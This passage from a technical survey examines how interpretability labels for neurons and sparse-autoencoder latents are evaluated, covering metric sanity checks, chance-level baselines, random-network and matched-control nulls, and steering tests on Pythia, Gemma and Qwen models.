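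Two sanity checks generalise this example. Both start from a neuron and its correct concept. The missing labels test deletes the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the concept to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. A metric passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly. For real neurons in vision and language models, the shares were:

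| Metric | Missing labels (%) | Extra labels (%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept given firing) | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fails |
| P(firing given concept) | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fails |
| AUROC, predicting firing from the concept | 95.0 | 59.2 | Fails |
| AUROC, detecting the concept from the activation | 52.8 | 100.0 | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fails |
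| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 87.8 | 60.3 | Fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | Passes |

Cosine similarity also passes, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations can ruin it.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron fires on 0.1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled with the concept mislabels only another 0.1%. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0.999, and AUROC for predicting firing falls by less than 0.001. But F1 falls to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5, however rare the concept is. The same weakness affects auto-interpretation scores based on a sample of top-activating and random examples. An overly broad label for a rare latent rarely applies to any of the random examples, so the sample rarely exposes its false positives.

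Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, F1 and IoU scored 0.81, and P(concept | firing) scored 0.67.

Their diagnosis of the BERT illusion is correct but incomplete. Bolukbasi and colleagues used every sentence when they divided each corpus into fifths, and most trends still did not appear in all four corpora. A good F1 over all of Quora would show that "song meanings" describes neuron 221 on Quora, but not that it describes the neuron on novels.

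### Chance levels of F1 and intersection-over-union

F1 and IoU pass both checks, but their chance levels depend on base rates. Suppose a concept holds on a share *p* of inputs and a neuron fires independently on a share *q*. Both then occur together on a share *pq*. F1 is twice this share divided by *p* + *q*, and IoU is this share divided by the share of inputs with at least one of the two:

chance F1 = 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

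chance IoU = *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

| Concept (*p*) | Firing (*q*) | Chance F1 | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

An F1 of 0.3 is worse than chance in the first row and thirty times chance in the third.

For any given neuron, both chance levels rise with *p*, so a search for the best-scoring label favours common concepts. If a neuron fires on 20% of texts, including every text about chess, and 1% of texts are about chess, the label "chess" gets an F1 of 0.095 and an IoU of 0.05. The label "contains a comma", which is true of 90% of texts and unrelated to the neuron's firing, gets 0.33 and 0.20. "Chess" is a poor label because it covers only a twentieth of the firing, but it carries some information about the neuron. Correlation ranks the two correctly, with 0.20 for "chess"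 and 0 for "contains a comma", because its chance level is 0 at every base rate. Rescaling F1 as (F1 − chance) / (1 − chance) also ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.08 and 0.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for the logical combination of concepts with the highest IoU for each neuron. In a model that predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first, the best formula for unit 473 was that the first sentence contains a noun and the second does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". The formula's IoU was 0.586, but nearly any pair of sentences fits it. If 95% of pairs do, a neuron that fires on 60% of pairs at random would score 0.58. Mu and Andreas sensibly called the unit "unclear", and gave clear descriptions to units that scored only about 0.12, such as one sensitive to gender.

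In their image model, the best single concept for each neuron had an average IoU of 0.059, which is more impressive than unit 473's 0.586. Only the top 0.5% of activations counted as firing, which keeps the chance level below 0.005 for any concept. Choosing the best of about 1,100 concepts raises the score that luck can produce, but not enough to change the comparison.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the search to weaker activations and found that a neuron's label changes with the range of activations. When the activations were random, the search defaulted to concepts present in almost every image, as the formulas predict.

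A label can score above chance solely because of the dataset's composition. In the invented corpus of fiction and manuals, the label "deception" has an F1 of 0.23, against a chance level of 0.13, and genre accounts for the whole difference. The two sanity checks can't detect this because they add and remove labels without regard to genre.

### Latents that predict a dataset for the wrong reason

Labeled datasets seem to offer a way around top-activating examples, since a researcher can look for the latent that best separates the two classes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this for 113 datasets with the model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they took the 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes and kept the one that classified best by itself. GPT-4o then labeled the winners by auto-interpretation. Many labels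 fitted the task, but others did not:

| What the dataset separates | AUROC | Auto-interpretation label |
|---|---|---|
| Italy from other countries | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Headlines from Obama's presidency from others | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often mathematical |
| ChatGPT's writing from human writing | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data |
| News topics (three datasets) | 0.988–0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |

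In the first row, the label is probably wrong, because a latent that separates Italy from other countries so well must respond to something Italian. In the second row, the label may be correct, and the mistake would be to name the latent after Obama's presidency. The latent for ChatGPT's writing fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary linear probe had learned the same shortcut. The researchers attribute the news-topic results to text length, and the same latent also separated short texts from long ones perfectly.

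Researchers who look for "reasoning" latents by comparing two corpora run the same risk of picking up some other difference between them.

Even a label that fits its dataset can be too broad. One latent, whose label was about living rooms and parlours, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire at all on the French phrase. The latent responds to English words for the room, not to any mention of the room, and testing it only on English text could not have revealed the difference.

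## Convincing labels from networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, yet it can contain latents that respond reliably to particular words. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such networks and labeled the latents by auto-interpretation. For the largest model they tested, the labels scored about as well as labels from the trained version of that model.

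### Sparse autoencoders on random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights throughout, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the model adds context;
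- a control, which is the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that no word looks the same twice.

They trained SAEs on the activations of each version at several layers and drew 100 latents from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a label for each latent from its top-activating examples. In a test called fuzzing, the same model then received texts with some tokens marked and judged from the label whether the latent fired on those tokens.

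In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and Anthropic's researchers had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random versions of a one-layer model. On the 1-billion-parameter model, a very small SAE reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, but its labels scored about as well. SAEs trained on too little text scored lower, especially in later layers.

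Some of the labels from random networks sound abstract. In a model with random weights throughout, one latent fired on "Christian". Of its top three examples, two mentioned Hans Christian Andersen and one mentioned Christian leaders. The label described proper nouns and other words related to religion or technology. Another latent fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and its label described people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the labels might conclude that a random network represents religion and authority.

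A high score doesn't rule out such mistakes. In the trained model, one latent's examples were mostly names such as Kreikas and Kreber. Its label, which described words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or renewal, scored 0.961, presumably because it contained the right letters.

### Why words survive random weights

A token enters the network as an embedding vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Random layers add arbitrary outputs, but they apply the same calculation every time, so different occurrences of a word still produce similar activations. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for that word. In random versions of the largest model, Heap and colleagues found a latent for "small" at layer 12 and one for "tasks" at layer 24. Fuzzing is easy for such latents because the correctly marked token is nearly always the same.

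The control supports this explanation. It has trained weights but no consistent vectors for words, and its labels score near chance. Labels for the random versions, which do have consistent vectors, score well even though their layers are untrained. So the score depends more on whether words have consistent vectors than on whether the network has learned anything.

A little algebra shows why random weights need not destroy this structure. Suppose each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

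*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of *z* are active, so an SAE can still look for them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may create new sparse structure. In a small experiment, Heap and colleagues passed unstructured random vectors through a random two-layer network, and the outputs were easier to encode sparsely than the inputs. They did not determine whether preserved or newly created sparsity matters more in random language models.

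### Common tokens take up many latents

SAEs also devote many latents to words when the network is trained. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) traced this to the base rates of tokens. SAE training minimises the average reconstruction error, to which common tokens contribute the most. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small, the error was lower for more frequent tokens. They estimated that 35% to 45% of its latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs.

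Their remedy is to give the SAE a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary:

*x* ≈ *b* + lookup(*t*) + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here *t* is the current token, and lookup(*t*) starts as the network's activation for that token without any other text. The lookup table supplies the part of the activation that the token alone predicts, so the latents reconstruct what context adds. These SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents fired on any token presented by itself.

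### Measuring how abstract a latent is

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random networks. For each latent, they calculated the share *p*ₜ of its total activation in the top examples that fell on each token *t*, and then the entropy of these shares:

entropy = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

Entropy is 0 if the latent fires on only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models.

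High entropy together with a high label score is a better sign of an abstract latent than high entropy alone. The control had high entropy throughout, but this was because its latents fired on unrelated tokens that no label could describe. Some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and high scores, whereas in the random versions the scores tended to fall as entropy rose. One trained latent at layer 16 scored 0.957, and its examples included street numbers in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany. This latent probably depends on context, because the same numbers occur in many other settings. But its label, which described reference numbers in formal documents, was too vague.

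Entropy measures the variety of tokens a latent activates on, and that variety is only loosely related to meaning. A latent that activates on "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" has higher entropy than one that activates only on "dog", but it is no more abstract. A latent for a concept that people nearly always express with one word will have low entropy, even if it responds to the word's meaning.

Dooms and Wilhelm instead rated latents by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from. Their scale ran from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. In one common type of SAE, adding the lookup table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0. They rated only 20 latents per SAE and advise caution about the result.

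### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change.
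- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can change only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random pattern of activations, and training adjusts only its firing threshold and the decoder.

The three main tests were run on Google's Gemma-2-2B. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini used a latent's label to distinguish 50 texts on which the latent fired from 50 random texts on which it did not. The sparse probing test picked the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, then classified the texts by that latent alone. The causal editing test replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

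The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. The best baseline differed from test to test, as their results for one type of SAE show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
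|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across two models and several settings, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the SAE with a frozen decoder in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. But on the probing test, where chance is 0.5, the SAE with a frozen decoder achieved most of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

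The baselines also learn more than their names suggest. A label describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder can learn directions too. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to it. That is far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

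The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest baseline for labels. About 30% of its latents got labels scoring above 0.7. The trained SAE did much better, with an average score of 0.90, but 30% is a large share for latents that respond to random patterns.

### Rare features that the SAE misses

Nobody knows which features an SAE should find in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real text. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity.

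All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. With the feature frequencies chosen for the experiment, the most common 8% of features, those active in more than about 3% of samples, account for over half of all feature activity. An SAE that captures them can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features.

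When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them but the other three types recovered almost none, so rarity was not the only problem. TopK did not keep this advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions also came close to the fully trained SAE.

This matters for concepts such as deception, which may be rare in the data used to train an SAE. Such a concept may have no latent of its own, but a search for the best-fitting latent will still return one.

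### Choosing the best of many latents

The more latents there are to choose from, the better the best one will look, even if none has learned the concept. Suppose that unrelated latents classify 200 texts, half of which contain a concept, and that each latent has an even chance of being right on each text. A single latent will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If the latents are independent, the best one will typically score:

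| Number of latents | Best score on 200 texts | Best score on 2,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 128 | 59% | 53% |
| 4,096 | 63% | 54% |
| 73,728 | 65% | 55% |

The last row uses the size of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. Chance level for the chosen latent is therefore the best score that the same number of unrelated latents would produce. Researchers can remove this luck by choosing the latent on one set of texts and scoring it on another, where an unrelated latent will again average 50%.

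A second effect persists on new texts. Among many random directions, some lie closer to the concept's direction than others. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 to any given direction, about four times the usual size. If activations vary mainly along fewer dimensions, the match will be closer. The resulting correlation is real, although the SAE did not learn it. Measuring this effect requires an untrained SAE with the same number of latents.

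Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied this baseline to two vision models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each attribute or object, they took the highest F1 score of any latent, then averaged these scores. An untrained SAE's average rose steadily on both datasets and with both models as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's average from that of a trained SAE of the same size.

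They also checked whether the chosen latents respond to the concept itself. They used an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene, and measured whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. Trained SAEs passed this test to varying degrees, while untrained SAEs scored near zero. With one type of SAE on the bird photographs, the match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply.

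Several existing measures did not reliably distinguish trained from untrained SAEs. One of them, which compares how images cluster before and after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE.

### Dead salmon and the choice of null

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and uncorrected testing is a problem in interpretability too.

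*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tests whether the average activations correlate with whether each review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove them, but a probe on the same activations also did better than chance. The probe's result is harder to dismiss as luck, because words such as "awful" can remain recognisable after passing through random weights.

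The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or comes from many uncorrected tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- **Mismatch:** the researcher measures one thing and claims another, as in the step from "decodable" to "computed".

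The random BERT shows the first and the last of these problems. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem. If all the deceptive texts in a dataset are fiction and all the honest ones are manuals, the labels "deception" and "fiction" fit equally well. Comparing the trained network with a randomly weighted one might show that training produced the latent, but not which label is right.

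The proposed remedy for the other false discoveries is to run the same analysis on a family of altered networks or datasets, each of which tests a different explanation:

| Null | What a result that beats it suggests |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Training contributed to the result |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers with new random weights | What that block learned matters |
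| Random rotation of the activations | The individual neurons matter |
| Partly trained network | Later training contributed |
| Shuffled concept labels | The method is not just fitting arbitrary labels |

The right null depends on the claim being tested. Rotating the activations can test a claim about a single neuron but not one about a linear probe, because the probe's vector can rotate with them and do just as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues made much the same comparison in BERT and found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons.

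Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 randomised versions of the network. Part-of-speech probes did better on trained BERT than on the randomised versions only in the middle layers, because much of the information about part of speech is already in the embeddings and survives random layers.

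A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the final layers of the trained model did significantly better. Some of the geographic information was therefore in the embeddings, and the trained layers preserved or added information that random layers lost.

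### What a good score from a random network implies

Suppose that 90% of latents from trained networks pass a test and 85% of latents from random networks do. If a latent is equally likely to have come from either kind of network and it passes, the probability that it came from a trained one rises from 50% to 51.4%. The test therefore provides almost no evidence for or against the trained latents.

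Some labels from random networks are correct. If a latent fires only on "tasks", then "the word 'tasks'" is an accurate label, whatever the network's weights. But it would be a mistake to infer that the network has learned a concept of work or responsibility. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that an SAE may faithfully represent the simple computation that a random network performs.

Trained and random networks can also differ much more when concepts don't correspond to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues discuss an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts are rare and already have their own words. A knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a latent that responds only to one move in the game record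 can't detect it.

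## Token-enriched latents against controls with the same firing rate

Besides using random networks, researchers can compare a latent with others in the same SAE. These latents fire at very different rates, and a latent's firing rate limits its lift. By Bayes' rule, lift equals P(firing | concept) / P(firing), so it can't exceed one divided by the firing rate. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens can have a lift of up to 200, while one that fires on half of them can't exceed 2. Firing rate also matters when researchers remove a latent to see what it does, because removing one that fires often disturbs more of the model's predictions, whatever its label.

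Researchers can account for both effects by comparing a latent with others that fire about as often. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* does this before testing whether a latent affects the model's output. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses such controls in a causal test of single-token labels. Nearly all the controls failed the test, but so did more than half of the labeled latents.

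### Labeling latents by the next token

The researchers trained four SAEs, two on Pythia-160M (at layers 4 and 8) and two on Pythia-410M (at layers 8 and 16). The SAEs had 6,144 or 8,192 latents, of which 32 were active at a time. The text consisted of 1,200 sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 60% of the text to train the SAEs, 20% to label the latents and 20% to test the labels. Each part was a continuous block, so the three contained different articles.

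For each latent, they treated the next token as the concept and calculated the enrichment, or lift, of every candidate token. They used the token with the highest enrichment as the label, and the label passed if its enrichment was above 4.

At first, rare tokens produced high enrichment scores from little evidence. Suppose a latent fires five times in 100,000 tokens, each time before a word that occurs only those five times. Its enrichment is 20,000. A latent that fires before all 500 occurrences of a more common word, and nowhere else, has an enrichment of only 200, although the evidence for its label is much better. In an early run, the twelve highest-scoring latents had labels that occurred between 3 and 29 times. The researchers therefore required each label to occur at least 60 times in the labeling text. Between 605 and 1,453 latents per setting then passed the threshold, and they tested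 the 150 most enriched in each setting.

A token can meet a minimum count even if all its occurrences are in one article. Of these 600 latents, 118 were labeled "send", the second half of the name Townsend. This token occurred 140 times in the labeling text, always in the same article, and never in the test text. That article took up at least 47 of the 240 labeling sequences, so a latent that fired throughout it, whatever word came next, could have an enrichment of about 5 for "send" and pass the threshold. The latents with labels too rare to test had a median enrichment of 52.6, so most of them were responding to something more specific than the article. But we can't tell from one article whether they would respond to the name anywhere else.

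### Sixteen nulls that failed

To check the enrichment test, the researchers applied it to four nulls in each setting:

- a random direction;
- the direction of the most enriched latent, with its coordinates shuffled;
- the same direction, unshuffled, with random noise added;
- the latent with the lowest firing rate above zero.

All 16 scored 1.2 or less. The researchers acknowledge that this tests little, because even the noisy copies scored only 1.0 to 1.2, while the original latents scored 137 to 187. The noise was 0.6 times as long as the original vector, so the copies still pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of about 0.86).

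The random, shuffled and noisy directions probably scored low because the researchers counted them as active wherever the activation had a positive component along them, whereas a latent in these SAEs fires only when it is among the 32 strongest on a token. A direction that is active on at least a quarter of tokens can't have an enrichment above 4, whatever it represents. Controls with the same firing rate as the latents would have been a harder test. In an earlier run that used a different definition of the concept, one noisy copy passed with an enrichment of 69.

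### Removing the latent

If a latent's label is "of", removing the latent should make the model worse at predicting "of". The researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation, ran the rest of the model and measured the change in loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it rises when predictions get worse. For each latent they calculated

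*S* = (Δ*L*₁ − Δ*L*₀) / SE(Δ*L*₁ − Δ*L*₀)

Here Δ*L*₁ is the average rise in loss where the labeled token comes next, Δ*L*₀ is the average rise everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference, calculated across sequences. A label had support if *S* was above 1.96 and Δ*L*₁ was positive. Subtracting Δ*L*₀ accounts for the general rise in loss that removing almost any active latent causes to some degree.

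Each latent had three controls from the same SAE, with similar firing rates and average activations but different labels. The researchers removed each control and tested its effect on the original latent's token. They counted the controls as supported only if at least two of the three passed.

| Setting | Latents tested | Labels supported | Controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
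| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

The overall difference is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.58 that allows for latents sharing a label. The table leaves out 191 latents whose labels were too rare in the test text and four that had no suitable control. If the untestable labels count as failures, support falls to 0.31.

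The figure of 0.005 understates how often controls pass, since a label had to pass only one test while at least two of its three controls had to pass. With a single control per latent, the rate was 0.02, close to the chance of about 0.025 that a latent with no special effect on the token has an *S* above 1.96. Labels passed about twenty times as often as chance would predict, and neither firing rate nor activation strength explains the difference, so enrichment is informative.

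Even so, 55% of the labels for the most enriched latents in each SAE failed. Stricter selection would have helped only a little, since support was 0.55 among the 25 most enriched latents per setting.

The researchers wrote down their main comparison before the first run with matched controls, but changed much of the method afterwards. That run used one control per latent, matched only on firing rate, and took the current token as the concept instead of the next one. It also erased everything along the latent's direction, including what other latents contributed. Support was 0.46 for the labels and 0.07 for the controls. The later changes can't be treated as planned in advance, but they barely altered the share of labels with support. The main change was in the controls, which also had to match on activation strength.

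### Can the test miss a real effect?

A label can fail because it is wrong or because the test missed the latent's effect. To measure how often the test misses effects, the researchers applied it to directions that should matter. For each label, they removed the gradient direction, along which a small change to the activation most increases the model's score for the label's token. The test detected 90% of these directions in the two Pythia-160M settings, where labels had support of 0.40. If it also detects 90% of real effects from latents, correcting for missed effects raises support only to about 0.44, so they explain few of the failures.

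That estimate is probably optimistic, because gradients, unlike latents, are chosen for their effect on the token. It also doesn't apply to Pythia-410M, where removing the gradient often harmed the labeled token less than other tokens. At layer 8, the test detected only 7% of the gradients but supported 42% of the labels, which suggests the gradients were the problem.

Removing a correctly labelled latent can also make little difference, because other latents can make up for it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed latents tied to a single word. The model's score for the word fell significantly more than with controls of similar activation strength in 178 of 208 layers, but the size of the effect depended on the SAE. They also ranked the tokens each layer favoured before and after the removal. With SAEs from LlamaScope,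 a public collection for Llama models, the word's rank stayed within twice its earlier value for 96% to 98% of latents, compared with 62% to 71% for a similar collection for the Gemma-2 models.

Cho and colleagues found that removing latents from the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing them from the first quarter. This may partly explain why labels had more support at the deeper layer in both Pythia models.

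*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives an example of latents that compensate for one another. The researchers subtracted the directions of three related latents from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. Subtracting any one of them left recipes and instructions readable. When they subtracted all three at the same strength, 7 of 72 answers contained invented codes in place of content, such as a soup recipe whose main ingredient was "Tomato Vc. 100+". This pattern appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount, and in 1 of 90 when a single latent did.

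A latent may also matter without having a consistent effect on any one token. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output. Few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. Latents involved in copying words or following rules from the prompt mostly had scattered effects, presumably because the correct next word differed each time. Such a latent would fail a single-token test, and its single-token label would be wrong, but it would still contribute to the model's output.

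Mistakes in the test can hide an effect completely. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test in a toy model that assumed a latent always points the same way as the feature it represents. One latent pointed the opposite way, and the test measured an effect of exactly zero.

A second intervention in the Pythia study added each latent's direction where the latent was inactive, to test whether this improved prediction of the labeled token. This addition test supported 65% of the labels, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the removal test. Only 30% failed both tests. The addition test had no matched controls, so we don't know how many unrelated latents would pass it. Failing the removal test is therefore a reason to withhold a label until there is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the latent is unrelated to the token.

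### When matching widens a gap

In the Pythia study, matching made the controls look less like the labeled latents, but it can also make a suspicious difference larger. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked whether the latents that contribute most to an SAE's activity have good labels. They defined a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. A language model labeled each latent, then used the label to rank three texts by how strongly the latent fired on them. Guessing gives the correct order one time in six.

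The most dominant quarter of latents scored 1.6 percentage points lower than the rest. They also fired more often, which might have explained the gap. Zhang and Wang paired each dominant latent with a less dominant one from the same SAE, matched to within ten percentile points in firing frequency. The gap grew to 2.1 points, and was 2.5 with a limit of five percentile points and 2.0 with a limit of twenty.

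An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose labels for less dominant latents score 65% if the latent fires often and 60% if it fires rarely, and labels for dominant latents score three points lower in each case. If 60% of the dominant latents fire often but only 40% of the others do, the average score is 60% for dominant latents and 62% for the others. The overall gap is two points, compared with three between latents that fire equally often, because more of the dominant latents fire often and this raises their average.

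It is uncertain whether this happened in the real data. The 95% intervals, 0.9 to 2.3 points before matching and 1.1 to 3.1 after it, overlap heavily. About 30% of the dominant latents had no match and dropped out, which could also have changed the gap. The result shows that firing frequency alone can't explain the lower scores, but Zhang and Wang point out that the content of the latents still might. For instance, labels of the low-scoring dominant latents mentioned XML tags more often than other labels did.

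### What a permutation null leaves open

Matched controls preserve a suspected confound. A simple permutation null removes it along with everything else, so a latent can exceed the null by a wide margin and still have the wrong label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Qwen introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. They compared the average activations of about 32,000 latents on 1,633 introspective answers that used philosophical vocabulary and 1,994 practical answers.

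The largest difference for any latent was 31.55. Across 200 random shuffles of the answers between groups, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. Taking the largest difference after each shuffle accounts for choosing the best of many latents. But the original groups differ in topic, format and vocabulary, and shuffling removes all of these differences at once. The result therefore shows that at least one latent distinguishes the groups, but doesn't establish which concept should label it.

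They tested the labels of other latents from the same comparison by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. One latent had the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered this latent while asking Qwen about its own nature and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. In the last column, an answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and has a reasonably varied vocabulary.

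| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer (%) | Intact answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1 | 29.2 |
| −500 | 72.9 | 89.6 |
| 0 | 87.5 | 92.7 |
| +500 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| +1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the latent produced disclaimers, strengthening it should have kept them frequent. At a strength of +500, Qwen instead began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label names a context in which the latent is active, not what the latent does. The evidence from Qwen is messy because only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were intact.

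A latent in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label gave cleaner text, with nearly 89% of answers intact at a strength of −200. At that strength, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. If the label is right, weakening the latent should reduce disclaimers, so only the change of voice is evidence against the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened 50 Qwen latents and found no further clear cases. They do not estimate how common such labels are.

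The base rate of disclaimers may explain the Qwen label. The latent's top examples came only from introspective answers, and two of the four that the researchers used for relabeling opened with a disclaimer. On a separate set of introspective questions, 23% of Qwen's unsteered answers contained one. At that rate, at least two of four unrelated answers would contain a disclaimer more than a fifth of the time. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.7 labeled the same four examples without mentioning disclaimers. Both described introspective reflection, which fits the contemplative voice much better.

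## Reasoning latents that respond to words such as "wait"

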